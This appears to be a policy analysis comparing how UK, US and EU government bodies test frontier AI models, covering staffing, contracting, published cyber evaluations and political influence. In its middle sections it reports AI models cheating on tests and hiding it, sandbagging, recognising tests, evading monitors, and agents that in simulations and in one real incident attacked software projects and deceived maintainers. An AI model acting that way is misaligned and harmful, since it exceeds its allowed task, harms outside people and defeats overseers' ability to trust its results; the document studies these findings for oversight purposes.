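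Judging a test takes much less labour than building one. If 5% of the answers in a 600-question benchmark are wrong, a chemist who checks 60 questions at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. At half an hour per question, the check takes 30 hours. Staff can also rerun part of the test on a model whose abilities they know. NAAIMES advises evaluators who use automatic marking to compare a sample of the marks with human judgements. Judging whether a high score means that a novice could make a weapon is harder and requires someone who understands the threat.

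AISI probably has these skills, since it builds many of its own tests. The US centre has good experts but so few that one large contract could occupy much of the team.

The AI Office is the most exposed. It still had no lead scientific adviser when it opened its tender in May 2025. If its 36 evaluation staff only supervised the six lots, each lot would have six people. That compares well with the Army's network team, but they also have to read companies' safety documents and prepare investigations. They can't leave the final judgement to a supplier, because the Office would have to defend that judgement if a company challenged a fine.

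The comparison with defence is limited because the Army and the Coast Guard had tied decades of equipment to one contractor. A bad AI benchmark might waste a million euros and a few months, and another supplier can replace it. AI evaluation contracts are also small enough for a body to split them, have two suppliers compete or stop after a poor result.

### The case for private evaluators

Private evaluators can pay more than governments and hire without government rules on grades or citizenship. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that his company could build tests like DualChem "over and over again" in any field the government cared about. Even if he was overselling, a company can add people to a project much faster than the AI Office can fill a post. AISI had 18 bidders, which suggests real competition for at least some of this work.

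Contracting can also make better use of scarce specialists. SecureBio's biologists can work for both the US and the EU, whereas governments hiring their own teams would compete for the same people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain to encourage a market for outside evaluators. Under their proposal, AISI would help define what a trustworthy evaluator must be able to do, and the national accreditation service would certify firms that met the standard. They accept that this would go beyond AISI's current mandate and warn against overstretching its technical staff.

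The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests a compromise in which the Commerce Department would fund a research centre outside the civil service. The centre could recruit from the same pool as industry but would have no commercial interests. The Pentagon has used such centres for decades. A centre would suit the United States better than a series of short contracts because its staff could keep working together and remember why earlier tests failed.

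Keeping the work inside government doesn't guarantee success either. The government led the work on the F-35 simulator, which was still years late. The case for contracting is strong where pay scales and hiring rules hold a body back. It is weaker where the body lacks access, because a developer that won't show an unreleased model to a government may be no more willing to show it to the government's contractor. The AI Office is an exception, since the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

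## What the bodies have tested so far, and how well

Money, staff and access are useful only if they lead to good tests. The three bodies' published evaluations are the best evidence of whether this has happened, although at least two of the bodies do far more testing than they publish.

### The public record

The table lists the main evaluations of particular models that the bodies published in 2025 and 2026.

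| Body | Model | Subject | Access | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Kimi K2 Thinking | Hacking, programming, science and mathematics | Open weights | After its November 2025 release | Best Chinese model at the time, but behind leading US models |
| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking | Early access | April 2026, before any general release | First model to complete The Last Ones |
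| AISI | GPT-5.5 | Hacking | Unclear | Spring 2026 | Completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | Open weights | July 2026, after release | Similar to closed models 4 to 7 months older |
| AISI | Five OpenAI and Anthropic models | Cheating in hacking tests | Unclear | July 2026 | Cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs |
| AISI and US centre | Kimi K3 | Hacking | Hosted version | July 2026, a week after release | Reached step 17 of 32 on average |
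| AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised attacks | Cyber filters off | September 2026, tested before release | Carried out attacks in 29.2% of simulations |
| AISI | Open-weight protein models | Biological safeguards | Open weights | October 2026 | Data filtering worked, but further training might undo it |
| AISI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking | Safeguards off | December 2026; GPT-6.2 Astra tested before release | Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run |
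| AI Office | None | | | | |

Eight of the nine evaluations deal at least partly with hacking, but the bodies also study other risks. AISI was testing models for chemical and biological dangers in May 2024, and in November 2025 it described tests for misaligned behaviour on a pre-release copy of Claude Opus 4.5. Hacking probably appears so often because a hacking score is safer to publish than a finding about pathogens.

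The table is therefore a lower bound on the work done. AISI has tested more than 30 models, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools two years of results instead of reporting on each model. The table misses even more of the US centre's work. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and publication has been halted since June, with at least one exception, the Kimi K3 assessment that appeared on NIST's website on 23 July.

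### A hardened network

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI planted no weak route in it, to see whether models could find one on their own, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range with three separate zones, for corporate, management and research systems. The defences included signed or encrypted internal traffic, security software on the machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Each model started on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no login. The model had to obtain the credential of the research zone's main administrator, and AISI gave it no guidance on how to do so.

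GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the runs were independent, this implies with 95% confidence that its true success rate is at least 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, and the other failed because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, never succeeded, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

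How the models succeeded surprised AISI as much as their score did. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. No model had done this in AISI's earlier ranges.

An unintended error in the range's router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI therefore treats the test as one of "assumed compromise", in which the attacker already has a foothold. The next version of the range will have separate tests for an attacker outside the network and one with a foothold. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the error weakens the comparison between models less than it weakens any claim that they could break in from outside.

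Several other features made the attack easier than a real one. The range had automated defences, but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections because they didn't work well on simulated machines. One of these guards stored credentials, which may have mattered because the goal of the test was to obtain a credential. The network was also small, with no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

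AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models could get further with a better set-up, a bigger budget or human help. That is reasonable for the models' general hacking ability, but not for their chance of breaking into this network from outside, which the router error may have inflated.

Irregular, a private evaluator, reached a different conclusion about one of the same models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The disagreement matters because one of OpenAI's criteria for its top cyber risk rating, "Critical", is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target. AISI's results support that rating for both Astra models.

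Both findings may be true if Irregular's targets were harder or gave the model no foothold. Irregular also measured evasion, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. If evasion has barely improved, active defenders might stop many of the attacks that succeeded on Zero Energy.

### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before the weights were public. Neither the UK nor the US government could have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights, but the assessment gave network defenders a few days' warning.

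The two bodies used two tests, one of which was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Models must turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, scored 24%. The benchmark also records how far each attack gets. At the final stage, an attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the strongest American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

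The second test was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, so it is a poor basis for ranking Kimi K3 against similar models. For a defender, it matters more that the model succeeded at all. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. In a real network, though, failed attempts might set off alarms, and the test range doesn't penalize them.

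The testers removed the American models' safeguards but didn't have to remove Kimi K3's, which did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The test therefore produced a finding about Kimi K3's safeguards as well as its ability. The safeguards finding is more lasting, because users can keep running the published weights whatever Moonshot does later.

UK AISI and CAISI call their assessment of Kimi K3 preliminary because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run. CAISI also places models on a common scale of hacking ability. It based Kimi K3's position on ExploitBench alone, but used more tasks covering a wider range of skills for the other models.

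### Open and closed models

Earlier in July, AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The gap gives defenders time to prepare, because once an open-weight model matches today's best closed models, anyone can use those abilities without the safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

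The gap was larger on The Last Ones, where each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags on long attacks. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in tests of models released between January and September 2025.

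AISI gives less weight to the range results because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. But only eight of the short tasks are at expert level, the level that matters most for serious attacks. Each model made five attempts at each of these, and 40 attempts per model are too few to detect a modest difference. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open models' full capabilities, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

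The estimate is retrospective, and AISI warns that it can't predict whether open models will soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 has since completed The Last Ones, though less reliably than Mythos Preview, which became the first model to do so about three months earlier. This one early result is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the gap is widening.

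### Credits in the companies' documents

Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit AISI, but not the US centre, with finding weaknesses. System cards are company documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests.

Such a credit is good evidence that AISI had access to the model and found a flaw the company accepted as real, because companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own products. But it is little evidence of how hard the flaw was to find.

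The US centre may have made findings for which it was not credited. It may have tested abilities instead of attacking safeguards, in which case it would have no vulnerabilities to report. It may also have passed its findings on in secret, especially if they came from tests on classified systems. It has found flaws before. In September 2025 OpenAI said the centre had discovered two new security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

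The contrast still deserves some weight because it appears in the documents of two rival companies that both had agreements with the centre. But it shows at most that AISI made more of the findings that companies chose to publish. The number of credits would also be a bad measure to reward, since a body that wanted more of them could collect easy ways past safeguards and neglect the slower work of measuring abilities.

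### Weaknesses that money won't remove

An institute with more money could run every test more often and still get wrong results if a model recognises a test and performs worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In an exercise AISI published in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform, and a second team tried ten methods of detecting them but could not identify them reliably. Training a model on a single correct answer brought out its hidden ability, but it also improved some models that had been hiding nothing. Permission to fine-tune models may therefore be more useful against sandbagging than a larger supply of tokens.

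The possibility that a model recognizes it is being tested is a particular problem for tests of how it chooses to behave. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which other AI models simulated the whole environment, so GPT-6 Astra could not affect any real system. The testers asked it only to complete a hacking exercise. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that it made fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It did such things more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The comparison between models is useful, but the 29.2% rate does not predict what GPT-6 Astra would do outside a test. A model that suspects a simulation might be more careful because it expects observers, or less careful because nobody can get hurt.

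Models can also cheat, which AISI defines as acting outside the scope of the task. Every model AISI has checked for this tried to cheat. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated.

Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging makes it look less capable, and testers can't assume that the two errors cancel out. Cheating is also hard to detect, because the models did not reliably disclose it when asked and often left it out of their written reasoning. Access to that reasoning is valuable, but testers still have to read what the model did.

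Tests also become less useful as models improve. Before April 2026 no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, but that no model had yet completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial controls. Soon afterwards a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

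Models saturated ExploitBench even faster. In July the strongest American models in the Kimi K3 assessment fully exploited about half of the vulnerabilities in the benchmark. Six weeks later OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The best models have passed Zero Energy from the start.

Testers can still use a range that every new model can complete to compare speed and cost. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor and cost 61% less per success. But such a range doesn't show what the models still can't do, which a government needs to know to judge how much time it has. More engineers could build more ranges, but nobody knows how hard to make a test for models that don't exist yet, as AISI discovered with Zero Energy.

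### The incident in July

AISI's most serious failure happened during a routine comparison of two cyber ranges. The *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceive the people running it. A volunteer noticed and refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm but admitted that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

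The agents had internet access because AISI had deliberately given it to them, as an attacker would, not because they had escaped. AISI had also turned off the companies' filters. It had accepted the risk of this setup with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. No one was monitoring the agents' actions as they happened. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour.

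The incident also affected the quality of the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its limits. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent, although the usual statistics assume they are. AISI also could not tell when the agents understood that their actions were real, and it described the evidence as mixed.

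Some of this depends on resources. AISI is adding live monitoring, tighter network controls and checks that every task has a proper solution, and it also planned an outside review by METR. But safer tests are often less realistic. On Zero Energy the models had no internet access, and the tests of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour used a completely simulated world. A real attacker can look things up and download tools, so containment may make models look less capable than they are.

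### Keeping up with releases

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together released at least seven from early September to the same date, including the restricted Mythos 5.1. In total, the three companies released at least 11 models in 11 weeks.

Suppose a full evaluation in one subject takes five people three weeks. Testing all 11 models would require three teams working continuously, or 15 people per subject. Covering four subjects (hacking, biology, safeguards and autonomy) would take 60 people. AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, could just about manage this if most of them did little else. The US centre and the AI Office's safety unit could not, since neither seems to have 60 people.

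Testing only the strongest model in each family would take much less work. It would be a sensible compromise for measuring maximum ability, but not for measuring safeguards, which can differ between models in the same family. An attacker who has to make many attempts may also find a cheaper model more useful.

Short test periods can still produce timely results. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, four days before the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to Thesis9, OpenAI said it then launched the model with tighter safeguards against high-risk hacking. AISI's findings became public only on 1 December. By then GPT-6 Astra, which had also beaten the range, had been out for almost three months.

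### How each body scores

| Measure | AISI | US centre | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Good for OpenAI and Anthropic, unclear for other companies | Probably good, but mostly unpublished | No published tests |
| Depth | Good on hacking, hard to judge elsewhere | Probably good on some models | No published tests |
| Timeliness | Good when it has early access | Good on Kimi K3, otherwise unknown | No published tests |
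| Validity | Fair | Fair in published work, otherwise unknown | No published tests |

AISI's coverage gets only a qualified score because its detailed public results come mostly from two American companies. The table of evaluations includes no Google DeepMind models. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it says it expects to test other companies' models too. It also lost early access to Mythos 5.1.

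The depth of AISI's testing is easier to defend. AISI has tested models without safeguards, and its staff have attacked the monitoring systems that companies use on their own internal models, which brings them closer to how companies work than testing a finished product would. The validity of its tests is only fair, because both the July tests and Zero Energy had set-up errors that affected what the models could do or what the tasks appeared to require. AISI disclosed the errors in both, so it might look worse than a body that tests no better but publishes less.

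The US centre has shown that it can do careful work. The report on the joint test of OpenAI's o1, US AISI (2024), describes how the testers built their agent, how many attempts they made, and how they expressed uncertainty and reviewed the logs. CAISI later compared Kimi K2 Thinking with American models in four fields and found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. These reports don't show how good the centre's tests of unreleased American models have been since then. Its scores for coverage and depth are based mainly on NIST's statements about how many evaluations the centre has done and how often companies supply versions with fewer safeguards.

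The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months and may be using its contractors' tests privately, so its empty column doesn't prove that it can't test. It is the only one of the three bodies that could score high on coverage without a company's consent, but it would first have to complete an evaluation.

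## From test result to government decision

Companies often fix the flaws that government testers report. Governments also need test results for their own decisions, such as whether to restrict a model or how urgently to warn hospitals about a new kind of attack. In 2026 the US centre's testers had little influence on such decisions, even when their own department formally made the decision.

### The US centre in 2026

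Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the US centre in April. The White House removed him after four days, which Transformer links partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was its acting director.

In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. In August members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. The Kimi K3 assessment still came out in July, but Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so this doesn't show that the centre could have published unfavourable findings about an American one.

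The centre also had only a small part in the decision to put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it shortly before it went offline. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people the president listened to, including former AI czar David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

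Politico named seven officials who took part in discussions when the White House first responded to Mythos, and none of them was from the centre. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access to its models. Transformer says the centre was just as peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

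This account relies partly on anonymous sources, and it can't rule out that the centre's results shaped what the seven officials believed. A test can show that a model is good at hacking, but it can't settle whether keeping the model from foreign customers justifies the harm to Anthropic and to allies who would have used it for defence. Still, it seems wrong that nobody had to ask the centre for its findings or explain why they set them aside.

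### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. About six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre, so the move may have formalised an existing arrangement.

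By 8 November, two former officials had told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. A more specific concern is that Cairncross's office made the September request to keep new models from AISI. An office that uses early access as a bargaining tool has its own interest in what the tests show and who hears about them.

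Others argue that the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos episode supports them, since Cairncross was one of the seven officials in those discussions. Testers who report to him are more likely to be heard than those who report to the head of a measurement agency.

Both sides may be right, because the centre may gain influence with the president's staff while losing independence and telling the public less. The fear of lost independence will look exaggerated if the centre resumes publishing, including on American models. If its budget rises towards the $27 million in the president's request, the optimists will have been right about money. Neither had happened by early November.

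Some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State. They argue that the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. A move would make the centre subject to a different department's priorities, but a president could still dismiss its director.

### AISI's influence without powers

The AI Security Institute has no more legal power than the US centre. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether ministers would give it statutory powers, Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. The government's position had softened a little by September 2026, when Narayan told the Commons business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

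AISI's influence comes largely from its people. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 AISI appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on defending their networks. Transformer reports that AISI's findings feed into regulation as well.

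These ties let AISI pass its findings to people who can act on them. If it discovers that a model can break into a certain kind of network, the National Cyber Security Centre can warn the people who run such networks, whatever the model's developer decides. But personal ties are fragile. A new prime minister could choose another adviser, who would have no obligation to read what AISI sends.

### The letter of 29 November

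AISI's access to the prime minister was unusually visible at the end of November. Its directors had warned Andy Burnham about companies using AI to build their next models in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). On 30 November, Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but said they remained highly uncertain.

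ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, summarised the letter's evidence, some of which concerned the speed of AI development. OpenAI said each of its researchers was directing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work for every day the researcher worked, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic said models were leading 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR estimated from internal data that this use of AI was making models improve about twice as fast.

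The rest concerned oversight. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor had flagged about 100,000 logs, and people had read about 50 of them. In AISI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised a test in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise it. When it monitored another model, it missed 19% of known rule-breaking. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because that reasoning made the behaviour sound justified.

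AISI therefore relied on the companies and METR for the evidence on speed, and contributed its own test results on oversight. That seems a sensible division, because AISI can't watch OpenAI's researchers work. But it means the companies could have weakened the warning by keeping their figures private. The 85% result also casts doubt on AISI's own tests of how models behave.

On 2 December the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave more detail in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which says that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. AISI's *Technical primer* on how AI builds AI is more cautious than some of the headlines, noting that people still set research priorities and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

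Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter, and also wrote to the Liaison Committee himself. He announced several measures, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.
- Britain will seek international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, that developers must report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, and that AI is a force for good.
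- AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.
- The government will review every department's cyber defences, after a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

The letter can't have caused all of this. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. He told MPs that those conversations, other leaders and AISI had all prompted his intervention. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions probably made the cyber review likely even without the letter.

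AISI's access to the prime minister still matters. Its directors could write to him on a Sunday and have him read their words to Parliament the next day, while the US centre could not publish even routine assessments at the time.

None of Burnham's four measures would let anyone in Britain stop a model's deployment. Twelve days earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee wanted decisions about which risks are acceptable to rest with ministers accountable to Parliament, rather than with AISI. Burnham's proposals would fill some of the other gaps, such as independent checks and incident reports, but only if companies or other governments agree to them.

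### Staying close to the companies

AISI needs companies to give it their next model, so some people doubt that it can also hold them to account. Taylor asked in October whether AISI was still fit for purpose. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, argued in 2024 that voluntary testing was too weak and that AISI should become part of a system with legal powers.

The greater worry is that AISI would make many small choices in the companies' favour, rather than lie about a result. It might describe a finding gently, delay publication until after a launch or leave a sensitive subject untested, and outsiders would not see any of these choices.

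AISI has published many findings that companies probably disliked. It reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects in simulations, and it supported the highest cyber risk rating for two OpenAI models. But OpenAI cooperated in both cases and could still sell the models. AISI can't order a company to withdraw a product, so its cooperative relationships haven't been tested by such an order.

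Liam Byrne, the business committee chair who was questioning Burnham, said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions protect trade secrets or security, but readers can't tell whether these did, and an evaluator that depends on the company is in a weak position to object.

Separating testing from enforcement would help. AISI could keep testing and advising while a regulator set the rules and imposed penalties, much as an accident investigator finds causes but leaves prosecution to someone else. Companies would still be wary if AISI had to pass everything it found to the regulator. Requiring it to report only serious dangers might preserve most of the cooperation, though companies would then argue about what counts as serious.

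### Three American bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

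| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

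The MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until an official approves it. Without such a requirement, a model normally goes on sale unless an official steps in, so an overworked regulator lets dangerous models through. Under the Act, an overworked regulator would hold up safe models too, which would give companies a strong reason to lobby for more regulatory staff.

A deadline can cancel that effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require the US centre to test frontier models before release. The centre could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as the centre's ability to keep up with every frontier release, which isn't very strong at $10 million a year.

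The FRONTIER Act's lack of binding standards could also make a decision to block a model hard to defend. Without a published standard, the official has to explain why this model is too dangerous when a similar one was not. The company could call the decision arbitrary, and after the Mythos affair it would have some grounds for suspicion.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because evaluators inside a company could see models that it uses internally and never sells. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, the rate AISI reported, models could by then complete tasks about 12 times as long as today's.

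Opponents say schemes like these protect the largest companies from competition. When Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A company with thousands of employees can absorb a compliance department and a two-month delay, but either could put a new rival out of business.

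European privacy law offers some evidence for this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation, websites dropped some of their outside technology suppliers and were more likely to drop small ones. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising.

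The comparison is imperfect because the privacy rules covered businesses of every size. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier laboratories in the United States, and a law limited to models at that level would not affect most start-ups. It would still burden a company about to reach that level. Developers of open-weight models might find approval especially hard to get because they can't recall a model after release. Public funding for the tests would remove part of the disadvantage, but it would not reduce what a delay costs the company.

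### The Pentagon's independent test office

The US Congress faced a similar problem with weapons in the early 1980s. The armed services tested equipment they badly wanted to buy, and lawmakers suspected that bad results were not reaching senior officials. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, over the Pentagon's objections.

The director is a civilian whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The director reports directly to the defence secretary, without needing any other official's approval, and has a legal right to the test records. The office must send Congress an annual report. Before a major weapon goes beyond low-rate production, the director must report whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The secretary can't make the final production decision until the congressional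 defence committees have that report.

The director can't veto a purchase. The secretary can buy a weapon even after reading that it doesn't work, but Congress will know what the testers found.

Test results have sometimes been enough to end a government program. In August 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after the government had spent about $1.8 billion on it. He said tests had shown that the gun was only marginally better than existing weapons, and that the improvement was not worth the extra cost.

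In the early 2010s the Pentagon's test office repeatedly warned that the Littoral Combat Ship was not expected to keep fighting after a serious hit, but the Navy kept ordering more. In 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel cut the planned fleet from 52 to 32, partly because he doubted that the ships could survive against a stronger enemy. The Navy ended up with 35 and began retiring them in 2021, decades early. The test office's reports probably helped limit the purchase, but the effect took years, and a frontier model would have had several successors in that time.

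The Pentagon kept buying the F-35 without the formal production decision, which exposed a weakness in the production rule. An AI law with a similar rule for "release" could fail in the same way if a company gave a model to millions of people but called the launch a preview.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. Critics in Congress feared the cuts would leave soldiers with poorly tested equipment.

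The office had been overseeing more than 200 programmes, or at least two for each employee. If it still oversees the same programmes, each remaining employee now has more than four. The office probably lost more capacity than this, since contractors had done much of the analysis. It will take years to find out whether the cut let bad weapons through, because faults in the weapons now being tested will become clear only after long service.

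Hegseth's order left the office's legal duties in place, and only Congress could end the reports it had required. But the law did not require a staff of 94 to write them, and a short report based on little analysis can satisfy a reporting duty almost as well as a thorough one. If Congress gives the US centre a duty to report, it should also protect the centre's budget and its right to see test data.

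### Ajax

Britain's Ajax programme had people to run the trials, specialists who recognised the danger and ministers who could stop the work. But warnings from the trial staff and specialists took too long to reach the ministers.

Ajax is a family of armoured vehicles. In 2014 the Ministry of Defence ordered 589 of them from General Dynamics UK under a contract worth about £5.5 billion. It originally expected the first to enter service in 2017. During trials, noise and vibration from the vehicles made soldiers ill.

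In December 2018 the Army issued a safety notice about the vibration that restricted how crews could use the vehicles and said the design would eventually need to change. The trials continued without the redesign until the ministry paused them in November 2020. It resumed them in March 2021 and stopped them again that June. It later identified 310 people whom the trials had exposed to the noise and vibration.

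David King, the ministry's director of health and safety, investigated and published his review in December 2021. He found that the Army had not believed it was harming people, particularly through vibration, because it tacitly expected soldiers to put up with such things. He also found that the procurement system did not give safety the same weight as cost, schedule and military capability. Jeremy Quin, the minister for defence procurement, told Parliament that the problems were cultural and involved several organisations.

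A second review, by the barrister Clive Sheldon, came out in June 2023 and looked at why senior people had not understood the trouble sooner. Sheldon found poor communication between the many bodies involved and a reluctance to pass bad news upwards. The delivery date encouraged this reluctance, because a trial officer who wanted to stop the tests was asking to further delay a programme that was already late.

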